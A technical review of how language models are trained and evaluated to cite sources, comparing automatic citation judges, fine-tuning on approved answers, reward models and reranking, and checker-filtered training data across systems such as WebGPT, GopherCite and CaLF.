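Many benchmarks for deep research never test their citation judge directly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) surveyed 17 benchmarks and found that the most common check is whether experts prefer the high-scoring reports. An expert can prefer a report for its organisation or coverage, so this check is weak evidence that the citation score is right. In Hwang and colleagues' own study, the experts agreed only 55% of the time. They conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems, but that checking the score for a particular quality requires people to rate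 that quality.

Automatic scorers are most dependable for ranking systems. Thakur and colleagues' human and automatic scores disagreed on some single sentences but put the competing systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 would be an identical order). Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels many of the errors. Training needs more reliable scores because it uses the score of each individual answer.

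### Where the scorers go wrong

Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts and attributed 66% of them to missed details or missing inferences. In one, the claim said a man had been an important Party member but "became a traitor". The source said he had apparently fallen out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 marked the claim as supported. Newer judges probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but human raters also tend to miss such small shifts in meaning.

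Long sources make details harder to find. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could score above 80% on datasets with short claims and evidence, but models without fine-tuning scored only around 60% to 70% on several datasets with longer evidence. Some pipelines shorten the source, which creates other errors. For example, Onweller and colleagues gave their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so a relevant page could fail the check if the subject came up later.

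Automatic judges also make arithmetic errors, which can lead them to penalise a model for a correct inference from its source. In one example from Li and colleagues, the claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The snippet says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 misread this as an absence since 1994 and rejected the claim. Li and colleagues blamed the human label, arguing that the snippet could not establish the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label looks defensible, although the snippet doesn't name the competition.

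A judge can credit support spread across several passages only if it is given them together. ALCE and LongCite join a sentence's sources before judging recall, so two passages that each give partial support can add up to full support. Thakur and colleagues graded only the first passage each sentence cites, to limit costs. The sentence about cycling would get 0.5 under that procedure, even if its second source supplied everything the first lacked. They had also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once, but it seemed to them to do better with one.

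Many automatic scorers see only a snippet of a page that the human rater saw in full. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors to this kind of mismatch. Some snippets lack a fact that appears elsewhere on the page, and others contain a name or pronoun that the rater could identify but the model could not. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally gave lower scores than people did because the cited snippets often contained phrases such as "he" or "our method". They suggest replacing such phrases with what they refer to before scoring, at extra cost. In ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark Hwang and colleagues studied, the judge sometimes has only the source's title, and the citation can still earn half credit.

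The most persistent problem is that automatic scorers are too lenient when a source only partly supports a claim. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verdict alone on data from the 2023 audit of search engines, it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims and rejected only 7% of the supported ones. When they asked it to reason first, it accepted 39% of the unsupported claims and rejected 17% of the supported ones. Stricter instructions to GPT-3.5 mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. In Thakur and colleagues' data from 2024, human assessors labelled 35% of pairs "no support", while GPT-4o labelled only 18% that way and mostly made up the difference with "partial support".

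Judges can also be too strict. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge gave the lower grade whenever it disagreed with an annotator. In the study of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, mostly borderline cases that it treated as overstated. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, wrongly accepted more claims than it wrongly rejected. No single correction would work for every judge, so anyone who uses a judge needs a sample of human labels from the same kind of material it will grade.

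Human labels used to tune a judge have to follow the same rule as the judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested people who give one verdict on a whole text, and argues that they do not apply the strict standard, under which a single unsupported part fails the text. If so, a judge that applied the standard perfectly would disagree with their labels, and tuning it to agree would make it more lenient.

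## Does fine-tuning on human-approved citations work?

Fine-tuning on citations that people wrote or approved is partly effective. It taught early systems to search, quote and link in the right form, and it made unsupported answers less common but not rare. After fine-tuning, about half of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions still failed when scored directly for support. Most of the later improvement came from a second model trained to tell good answers from bad ones.

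The evidence comes mainly from Google's LaMDA, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, three systems that appeared in 2021 and 2022. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful because they mostly hold the underlying model fixed within each system.

### LaMDA: rewriting the model's replies

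Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. To collect examples of well-sourced replies, they had crowdworkers steer conversations with the model towards factual questions. The workers decided whether each claim the model made about the world needed checking. If three workers all knew a claim to be true, it counted as common knowledge. For other claims, the worker sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the reply to fit the results and added links for anything taken from the open web. This produced 4,000 dialogues with 40,000 turns. The workers used the same text-only interface to the tools that LaMDA would use, so the model could copy each step.

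LaMDA learned two tasks from these records. The first was to write a search query, given the conversation and its own draft reply. The second was to write either a corrected reply or another query, given the draft, the query and the search result. For example, if the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the corrected reply gives 35.

In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that she had inspired the painter Miró, although his career ran from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim. In its final reply, LaMDA dropped it, mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and linked to a gallery page that confirmed this.

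After this training, LaMDA scored 73.2% on "groundedness" and 65% on "citation accuracy". Groundedness is the share of replies with factual claims that raters could confirm in some authoritative source, whether or not LaMDA linked to it. Citation accuracy is the share of replies needing a source that came with a link, and its definition does not require anyone to check that the linked page backs the claim. Neither score therefore measures support as defined earlier. In one published conversation, a user has 184,624 apples, gives away 18,371 and asks how many are left. LaMDA answers that there are 6 and adds a link. That reply would seem to count as accurately cited under the paper's definition.

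Only part of the groundedness score came from the rewritten replies. The pre-trained model, which had no search tool, already scored 57.9%. The researchers then trained it for conversational quality and safety and had it rank its own candidate replies on both. This raised groundedness to 67.9%, although none of that training was about sources. The rewritten replies and the search tool added the last 5.3 points.

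That figure understates the improvement, because LaMDA also began to state more facts. The share of all replies that contained supported facts rose from 50.5% to 62.3% in the same stage. Together, the two measures imply that the share of replies making a factual claim rose from about 74% to 85%, even as a larger share of those claims was supported.

Crowdworkers with access to the search tools still did far better than LaMDA. The fine-tuned model told one user that the film *The Queen* shows all of Alexander McQueen's fashion designs. It told another that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, and shortly afterward that he brought rock samples back from it. Thoppilan and colleagues write that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

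### WebGPT: imitation against learned preferences

LaMDA's results don't show whether imitation was the best use of the human work. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues trained several versions of the same model and had people compare their answers, so their results do show this, at least for overall answer quality.

For WebGPT, OpenAI first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser, each taking around fifteen minutes. It then fine-tuned GPT-3, its main language model at the time, to predict the person's next command. Since one command was to quote a passage, the model learned which passages people thought worth keeping as well as how to write an answer from them.

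The researchers then used about 16,000 of their 21,500 comparisons to train a reward model, and kept the rest for evaluation. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

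The researchers used these scores for reranking and for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from the imitation-trained version, because a model trained too hard to maximize a learned score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. People preferred the top-ranked of 64 answers to one from the largest imitation-only model (175 billion parameters) 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning answer to the imitation-only one 58% of the time.

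Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why reranking did better than reinforcement learning. A system that makes 64 attempts can try many searches and judge them after seeing the results, which helps when search results are hard to predict. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained and reranked models, so it may have been more likely to overrate the less familiar answers that reinforcement learning produced. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over reranking alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from.

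Reinforcement learning's initial advantage over imitation came partly from a poorly tuned imitation model. When the researchers adjusted how long that model trained and how randomly it chose words, much of the gap closed. Comparing a new method with a carelessly fine-tuned model will therefore make the new method look better than it is.

More demonstrations would have helped slowly. Doubling their number raised the reward score by about 0.13, so by the formula above, people would prefer the new model's answers only about 53% of the time. Matching the 68% that best-of-64 achieved would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, if the trend held that far. This rough calculation may explain why developers turned to comparisons.

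The reranked answers also beat those of the people who supplied the demonstrations 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since they would not expect a model to outperform people through imitation alone. They acknowledge that imitation alone could still do this if the model copied what people usually do and left out their occasional mistakes.

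These percentages all measure which answer people preferred overall. Unsupported information was the raters' first criterion, so better support probably explains some of the gains, but the percentages don't show how much.

### How GopherCite's developers trained it

Menick and colleagues measured separately whether the citations supported the answers. They built their training set from human-approved answers by Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, instead of paying for demonstrations.

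Gopher had not learned the format for cited answers, so for short factual questions the researchers showed it hand-written examples, each with a page, a question and an answer followed by a quotation. For longer questions, it worked better to have Gopher write an answer from the search results, then have simple software pick the passage that shared the most wording with that answer. The first training set had about 5,000 answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported.

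The researchers had considered using software to produce cited answers more cheaply from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions that comes with short answers and the Wikipedia paragraphs containing them. Models trained on these examples performed poorly and gave answers that lacked variety.

Fine-tuning on the approved answers lasted only 60 steps and used 5,151 different question-and-answer pairs of the roughly 13,700 that raters had approved by then. The researchers stopped as soon as the model no longer got better at predicting held-out examples, to preserve its general abilities and the variety of its answers. Each training prompt contained one to five web pages in random order, always including the source of the approved quotation. The model therefore practised finding the right page among several, but it never had to recognise that no page contained the answer.

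The researchers then trained a reward model, a smaller Gopher model with 7 billion parameters, on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which one raters preferred and whether each answer was both supported and plausible. They made 5,817 of the pairs from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims that people have marked as supported or refuted by passages from Wikipedia. In some of these pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", with the same quotation. In others, both answers were the same, but one had a real quotation and the other had a fake one assembled from random sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these artificial pairs and agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

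GopherCite used the reward model for reranking and for reinforcement learning, as WebGPT had. The reinforcement learning also penalised any answer with a badly formed quotation or a title that matched none of the pages. After each round, raters judged answers from the improved models and the cycle repeated, four times for short factual questions and twice more for longer ones.

### What each stage added

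In the final tests, an answer passed only if raters marked it both supported and plausible. The short questions came from Natural Questions, and the longer ones came from ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The ranges below are 90% confidence intervals from Menick and colleagues.

| Method | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
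| Prompting only, with the model writing its own quotations | – | 20.7% ± 6.1 |
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| RL, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| RL, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |
| Human reference | 83.5% ± 5.7 | – |

Fine-tuning clearly taught the model the format. After 60 steps, it quoted word for word about 75% of the time on new questions, even without the constraint that forced exact copying. Fine-tuning also taught the model, to some extent, to support its answers. On ELI5, the share of answers that passed rose from 20.7% with prompting to 36.4%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

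Simple alternatives did about as well, though. On ELI5, prompting Gopher and having software choose the quotation scored 42.1%, slightly above plain fine-tuning, although this method generated eight answers and picked one by word overlap. On Natural Questions, pairing a correct answer with the Wikipedia sentence that shared the most distinctive words with it scored 51.3%. This second method was given the right answer, but a fine-tuned model with 280 billion parameters should ideally still choose evidence better than a word-matching formula.

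Reranking made the largest difference. On Natural Questions, it raised the number of passing answers from 58 to 92 out of 115. The human reference answers passed on 96, but with so few questions, a gap of four could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning without reranking added 12 passing answers on each dataset. Its intervals overlap with those for plain fine-tuning, so either result alone could be luck, but the two are consistent with each other and with WebGPT's result.

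The jump from 58 to 92 also shows that fine-tuning had taught the model to cite well, but not reliably. For at least 34 questions, the model could write an answer that would satisfy the raters but didn't do so on its first attempt.

Two details of the test make reranking look better, or imitation look worse, than they might elsewhere. The 64 attempts rotated through different search results, so the reward model could choose among pages as well as answers, which wasn't possible with a single attempt. The people who rated the Natural Questions answers also came from the pool whose judgements had trained the reward model. The ELI5 raters were new, and reranking raised the fine-tuned model's score by 21 points on ELI5, compared with 30 on Natural Questions. But the questions also differed, so the raters may not explain the smaller gain.

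Menick and colleagues may also have stopped fine-tuning too early to see its full effect. They ended it when predictions on held-out examples stopped improving, but Nakano and colleagues found that their imitation model's reward score usually kept rising past that point. Longer training might have improved GopherCite's single answers, though it would probably have reduced the variety of answers available for reranking.

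The test questions were probably easier than most. The researchers kept only the ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which favours questions that a web page can answer. The best ELI5 result may also be slightly inflated, because they used 16 candidates after that number had scored highest.

It is unclear from these figures whether reinforcement learning helps once reranking is in use. It scored lower than fine-tuning with reranking on Natural Questions and higher on ELI5, but the intervals overlap in both cases. Menick and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower score on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers, as it did in WebGPT. It also used four ELI5 questions for every Natural Questions one, which may have tuned the model towards longer explanations.

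On ELI5, picking the answer with the highest reward score from a larger set of the reinforcement learning model's candidates lowered the share of chosen answers that raters found plausible. An answer can match its quotation and still be a poor reply to the question, as with the earlier answer about Tor domain names.

People didn't necessarily prefer the well-supported answers. GopherCite's best ELI5 answers beat the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Raters often based their choice on how an answer was organised, and GopherCite's claims tended to be shorter.

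### Why approved examples are not enough

The likeliest reason that imitation fell short is that approved examples contain no information about what makes a citation bad. For each example, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log P(approved answer | question, pages)

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by making the approved answer more probable. This makes other answers less probable, but it does not specifically target those with mismatched citations. Raters had rejected many such answers, and the researchers removed them before fine-tuning.

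The loss is also a sum over all the words in the answer. Suppose an answer says that magnesium tablets lowered blood pressure by 6 points. Whether the source supports this claim may depend entirely on the "6", but the loss gives that number no extra weight. The model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning the layout, the usual length of a quotation and the phrasing that approved answers share. Those are worth learning, but unsupported answers have them too.

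A reward model learns from the contrast between answers. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

where the probability comes from the difference in their scores, as in WebGPT. It can only reduce this loss by finding something that separates the two answers. When they differ in a dozen ways, that something might be length or fluency. The pairs made from FEVER leave much less room for shortcuts. If the same quotation follows a "yes" and a "no", the reward model has to work out which answer the quotation backs. The fake quotations are an easier lesson, because random sentences are usually off the topic, and spotting them doesn't require noticing that a source says 2 where the answer says 6.

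A model can therefore learn more from the same round of human rating if developers keep the rejected answers. GopherCite's fine-tuning used only the answers that passed, while the reward model learned from both good and bad answers. The researchers did not test fine-tuning on many more approved examples, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Reranking doesn't change the answering model, so without it the model writes unsupported answers as often as before. For each question, the large model has to write up to 64 answers and the smaller one has to score them all. Reinforcement learning improves the model's individual answers, but in both WebGPT and GopherCite the improvement was smaller than the one from reranking.

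Nakano and colleagues studied how to use a fixed amount of computing power per question, and found that some reranking was usually worthwhile but too much was not. A smaller model with a few attempts could be more efficient than a large model with one. For their smallest model, with 760 million parameters, four attempts was an efficient number.

### Declining to answer

A reward model can also help a system decide when to decline to answer. GopherCite had learned to answer every question, even when it had found no good source. Menick and colleagues made the system reply "I don't know" if the best candidate answer's reward score was below a cut-off. They could make it more or less cautious by moving the cut-off, without further training. WebGPT instead left the decision to the model, which was trained on demonstrations that included people dodging a question.

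When GopherCite answered every question, 80% of its answers on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. When it answered only 70% of them, the figures rose to more than 90% and more than 80%.

Abstention also loses good answers. On Natural Questions, GopherCite's best version gave about 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. If it attempted only 70% of the questions and got 90% of those right, it would give about 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, avoiding 15 bad answers but losing 20 good ones. On ELI5, where it made more mistakes when answering every question, the same calculation gives about 23 bad answers avoided and 13 good ones lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an unsupported answer does and how easily the user can look elsewhere.

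The researchers also tried measuring confidence by the probability the answering model assigned to its own answer. This worked less well than the reward score, both for the fine-tuned model and for the one trained with reinforcement learning, probably because an answer's probability depends largely on how predictable its wording is, and a mismatched citation can be as predictable as a good one.

When it could skip questions, GopherCite scored higher on Natural Questions than the human reference answers, which scored 83.5%. But the comparison favours GopherCite because the reference answers covered every question. The people who wrote them might also have scored higher if they could have skipped the hardest 30%.

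## Can automatic checkers replace human raters in building training data?

Automatic checkers can replace most of the human rating, and models trained on answers that pass the checks cite much better than the same models with prompting alone. The size of the improvement is uncertain because in two of the four main projects, the same checker was used to both filter the training data and score the results.

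GopherCite needed tens of thousands of human judgements. The later projects follow a cheaper recipe:

1. A model reads a question and some passages and writes one or more answers.
2. A checker, such as an entailment model, attaches citations to the answers or tests the ones already there.
3. The developers fine-tune a model on the answers that pass.
4. In some projects, the fine-tuned model writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

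Automatic checkers don't remove people entirely, since they were trained on older human labels. The projects used models from 2023 and 2024, so their absolute scores are dated. Most of the scores below come from two of ALCE's datasets, ELI5 and ASQA. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers.

### Three ways to build the data

*Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) described a method called AGREE. The researchers took 4,500 questions without reference answers and had a model write four answers without citations to each question, using five retrieved passages. TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE uses for scoring, then compared every sentence with every passage. If the best match scored above 0.7, the software cited that passage. If no passage scored above 0.5, it put the sentence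 on a list of unsupported sentences. The researchers kept the best-supported answer to each question and trained the model to write the answer, its citations and the list.

One training question is whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could have seen the bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The answer gives Wadlow's height as 8 feet 11 inches, then lists that sentence as unsupported. Unlike GopherCite's fine-tuning examples, this one shows the model how to flag a statement that lacks evidence.

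This training raised citation F1 on ASQA from 48.5 to 68.1 for text-bison-001, a Google model, and from 38.8 to 52.6 for Llama-2-13B. The starting figures are for the same models prompted with a few examples. Llama-2-13B reached 61.7 when it was trained on answers written by the stronger text-bison-001.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* introduced FRONT, which used ChatGPT to write the training answers. ChatGPT also screened out uninformative answers, and a checker trained on 8,834 human judgements from the 2023 audit of AI search engines removed poorly cited ones. This left 8,098 of the original 11,725 questions. ChatGPT then picked the extracts that supported each statement. The model learned to write the extracts before the answer, the reverse of GopherCite's order.

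A second stage used preference optimisation. Each pair had the same extracts, followed by either the approved answer or one from a weaker model. For Llama-2-7B, citation F1 rose at each step:

| Training on FRONT's data | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| Extracts before the answer | 67.4 | 46.2 |
| Extracts, then preference optimisation | 73.6 | 56.9 |

In *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 one or more related Wikipedia passages and had it write a question and a cited answer to fit them. They scored the results with TRUE and dropped every example with a citation F1 below 0.9, which cut the set from 31,823 examples to 13,225. They also mixed in random passages so that the model would learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

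Each preference pair contained a good answer and a bad one. Three kinds of bad answer were copies of the good one with random citations added, correct citations removed, or correct citations swapped for wrong ones. Only the citations differed in these pairs, so the model couldn't tell the answers apart by length or fluency. A fourth kind of bad answer came from a model that had seen only irrelevant documents. Preference optimisation on the pairs raised Mistral-7B's citation F1 from 76.2 to 85.7 on ASQA and from 37.2 to 64.5 on ELI5.

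### Filtered data against plain fine-tuning

*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between checked data and plain fine-tuning. Its method, CaLF, starts with four example answers that have good citations, plus up to 1,000 questions and the facts that a good answer to each should contain. The model writes varied answers, and the software creates more variants by swapping citations. An answer passes only if its citation recall, citation precision and coverage of the expected facts all exceed a threshold, which starts at 0.9 and drops if fewer than three answers pass. The model trains on the answers that pass and then writes new ones, for up to eight rounds.

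CaLF also changes the training loss, which in ordinary fine-tuning counts every word equally. It multiplies each word's part of the loss by a weight between 0 and 1:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ w_t × log P(word t | question, passages, earlier words)

Here T is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the answer, and w_t is the weight of word t. The weight depends on how much the checker's score changes, on average, when that word is added to different combinations of the sentence's other words. In a sentence about who played a part in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name gets a high weight and "of" gets a low one. Citation markers always get a weight of 1.

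The table gives citation F1 for three models with about 7 billion parameters each, averaged over ASQA and ELI5.

| Method | Llama-2-Chat | Mistral-Instruct | MistralOrca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 44.1 | 20.9 | 49.5 | 38.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.9 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| CaLF | 68.5 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 |

CaLF's average is 34.1 points above prompting and 15.5 above plain fine-tuning, which used only the four examples. So a developer with four good examples can get much more out of a model by adding machine-checked answers and weighting the important words. The comparison doesn't show whether CaLF would also beat plain fine-tuning on thousands of human-approved answers.

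Plain fine-tuning on four examples achieved more than half of CaLF's total gain over prompting. Much of that gain came from Mistral-Instruct, which cited very badly when prompted. The other two models gained only about 9 points on average from plain fine-tuning, whereas CaLF added another 13 to 17 points for each of the three. This fits GopherCite, where a little imitation taught the format but did not make the citations reliable.

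Aly and colleagues also ran a test with more human-approved data. They used 335 training answers from HAGRID, a collection of model-written answers, that people had marked as both informative and supported by their sources. MistralOrca scored 51.3 on ASQA after plain fine-tuning on all 335, and 80.0 after CaLF training that started from only four of them. But it scored 71.7 after plain fine-tuning on four ELI5 examples, so HAGRID's answers were probably a poor match for ASQA. Human approval of an answer's citations doesn't guarantee that the answer is a useful training example.

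The paper's abstract also reports a 10.5-point gain over "state-of-the-art methods", which is the lead over prompted ChatGPT. The lead was 24.8 points over Self-RAG, an open model trained to assess its own use of sources, but only about 3 points on average over Blueprint, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. However, Blueprint's answers to ELI5 questions contained 5.2% of the expected claims, compared with 17% to 19.5% for the CaLF models.

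The checked answers account for only part of CaLF's gain over plain fine-tuning. With MistralOrca, they raised citation F1 on ASQA from about 56 to 74, and adding the word weights raised it to 84. On ELI5, the checked answers added about 5 points and the weights another 10.

FRONT and A3 give more direct evidence that filtering helps. In FRONT, a model trained on the filtered answers cited better than one trained on the larger unfiltered set. Wang and colleagues found that filtering helped only with a strict cut-off, while lenient filtering mostly left them with fewer examples.

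### When the same checker filters and scores

If a checker wrongly accepts an answer for training, the model learns to write more answers like it, and the same checker may then count those as successes. For example, a checker that overlooks the difference between a fall of 6 points and a fall of 2 would approve an answer with that mistake for training, then accept the same mistake from the trained model. Even an otherwise unbiased test couldn't reveal the problem if it relied on that checker.

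AGREE and A3 used TRUE both to build their training data and to score the final answers. CaLF filtered its training data with AlignScore, which is much smaller than TRUE and has a different design and different training data, and FRONT trained its own checker. Both used TRUE to score the final answers.

To measure the effect of sharing a checker, Aly and colleagues ran a simplified CaLF with four filters. The middle column shows how well each filter detects summaries that don't match their source, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

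| Filter | Spotting inconsistent summaries | Citation F1 on ASQA, scored by TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| A DeBERTa-based checker | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.8 | 77.7 |

TRUE was only third best at spotting inconsistencies, but filtering with it produced the highest citation score. Judging by the filters ranked just above and below it, a filter of its quality should have produced a score of about 73. Using the same checker for both filtering and scoring therefore seems to have added 8 or 9 points. This is a rough estimate, since each run used at most 32 machine-checked answers and no word weights.

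Inflation of that size would be enough to change which method looks best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, A3 scored 78.3 on ASQA, FRONT 73.6 and CaLF 70.4. A3 would no longer lead if its score were 8 points lower.

Inflation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. AGREE's gain on ASQA with text-bison-001 was nearly 20 points. Ye and colleagues also had the model answer from memory and then used TRUE to attach citations, but this scored only 38.0. So using the same checker to choose and score citations doesn't guarantee a high score.

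Wang and colleagues also tried another filter, and citation F1 stayed at about 81. However, the new filter may have been used on only a small part of the data. The test used a version of A3 that added examples from scientific papers to the Wikipedia ones, and the total rose only from 14,500 to 14,790. If the new filter was applied only to the scientific examples, as these totals suggest, about nine-tenths of the data had still passed through TRUE.

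An independent filter doesn't remove errors from the final scoring, either. When Aly and colleagues changed one CaLF model's answers to cite every available passage after every sentence, TRUE's recall score fell from 84.1 to 75.6. Extra passages can't remove support unless they contradict the original ones, so most of the drop probably comes from TRUE's errors on longer text.

### What human evaluators found

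CaLF has the best evidence from human raters. They judged 180 answers from MistralOrca, 30 on each of three datasets after CaLF training and 30 on each after plain fine-tuning on four examples. Citation F1 was 91.5 for CaLF and 72.7 for plain fine-tuning. This gap of about 19 points is similar to the gaps measured with TRUE for the same model, 19 points on ASQA and 15 on ELI5. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the improvement was real.

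Three undergraduates checked 100 examples from the A3 training data, which had supposedly passed a citation F1 cut-off of 0.9. They judged 84% relevant to the question and 78% adequately supported by the evidence. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of high quality, but if the sample is representative, more than a fifth of the training examples train the model to cite inadequate evidence. The trained models might still cite more accurately than their data if the errors are scattered and the good examples share a pattern.

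FRONT's evaluators checked only the extracts, and confirmed that 94% of those for ASQA came from the document the model named, as did 92% for ELI5 and 86% for QAMPARI, ALCE's third dataset, in which each answer is a list. GopherCite's constraint on copying would have prevented invented quotations. FRONT's evaluators also rated how helpful the extracts were for answering the question, but didn't check whether each one supported the final claim. AGREE's results depend only on TRUE's scores.

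### New subjects and search systems

Models can carry much of this training over to unfamiliar material. Ye and colleagues trained AGREE only on Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a company's private customer-service documents. Text-bison-001's citation recall rose from 30.2% with prompting to 55.8% with AGREE. When the training questions came from one dataset instead of three, recall reached only 40.5%, so variety in the questions seems to matter.

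Training transferred less well from Wikipedia to the open web than the other way around. ASQA uses Wikipedia passages found by a search system that matches meaning, while ELI5 uses passages from a large web crawl found by a simpler system that matches keywords. After CaLF training on ELI5 questions, Llama-2-Chat scored 73.1 on ASQA, slightly more than after training on ASQA itself. But it scored only 36.5 on ELI5 after training on ASQA, compared with 66.5 after training on ELI5. MistralOrca also scored about 16 points lower on ELI5 when trained on ASQA instead of ELI5. Because the questions, documents and search system all changed together, these tests can't show how much of the loss came from the search system.

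### What happens to the answers

Answers sometimes lost content as their citations improved. In the A3 experiments, preference optimisation greatly improved Mistral-7B's citations on ELI5, but its answers included only 6.0% of the expected claims, down from 8.6%. GPT-4 included 14.2% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues found that some of their models' faulty answers copied irrelevant sentences from a single document. A filter that checks only citations will tend to pass such answers.

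AGREE left answer correctness almost unchanged for text-bison-001. On QAMPARI, however, Llama-2-13B's score for finding the expected answers fell from 21.0 to 17.1.

CaLF guards against this by requiring the expected facts in each training answer. Its models covered slightly more of the expected answers on ASQA than prompting did, but results on ELI5 were mixed. Human evaluators rated CaLF's ELI5 answers at 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.13 for plain fine-tuning. Aly and colleagues blame the search system, which often returned passages of little use. The CaLF model relied on those passages rather than on what it had learned in training, so its citations were more accurate but its answers were less informative.

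## Does rewarding good citations work better than imitating them?

Adding a reward for good citations usually produces better citations than imitation alone. But the two methods are hard to compare directly, because developers nearly always start with imitation, and some then use the reward to pick new answers for the model to imitate. The size of the improvement also depends on the quality of the examples the model first imitated.

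WebGPT and GopherCite used reinforcement learning with reward models trained on people's judgments of whole answers. Later projects score the citations directly, usually with an entailment model or a model judge.

### Separate rewards for answers and citations

An early comparison comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 3,000 questions from ALCE's three datasets. The model first imitated cited answers written by ChatGPT. After that, software scored its own answers in three ways:

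- **Correctness:** +0.2 for each expected fact that the answer contains and −0.2 for each one it misses.
- **Citation recall:** +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support and −0.2 for every other sentence.
- **Citation precision:** +0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence and −0.2 for each one that doesn't.

Huang and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning and applied each score at the point in the text it measured. For example, they penalized a bad citation at its closing bracket instead of at the end of the answer.

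They also used the scores to choose new training examples. The model built up eight partial answers at a time, writing two possible next sentences for each, and the software kept the eight highest-scoring of the 16 results. The model then trained on the highest-scoring finished answer, so it was still learning by imitation, but from its own answers.

| Llama-2-7B after | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
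|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 14.1 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| Imitating ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, then RL | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Imitation, then training on its best answers | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| All three | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating ChatGPT. On ASQA, imitation raised citation recall by about 61 points, and the rewards added only 3 more. On ELI5, where ChatGPT's own citations were weaker, the rewards added 11 points to recall and more than 14 to precision. Rewards can take a model far beyond its teacher, which imitation is unlikely to do. The final model cited better than ChatGPT on both datasets. On QAMPARI, citation scores stayed at about 19%.

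Training on the best answers worked better than reinforcement learning, much as reranking had for WebGPT, and the combination worked best.

Part of the gain from rewards may be an artefact, because Huang and colleagues used the same checker, TRUE, to reward citations and to score the final answers. In Aly and colleagues' test, sharing a checker in this way seemed to add 8 or 9 points. Huang and colleagues' gains on ASQA are no bigger than that, though their gains on ELI5 are bigger.

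Huang and colleagues also tested the model on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that it hadn't trained on. According to an automatic measure, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% after imitation to 66% after all three stages. The share of factually correct claims stayed just under 84%, and the answers contained 14% fewer sentences in total.

When Huang and colleagues added the three scores into one number for each whole answer, instead of keeping them separate, the final model's citation precision was about 7 points lower on ASQA and 10 points lower on ELI5. With a single number, the model gets no information about which sentences lowered the score.

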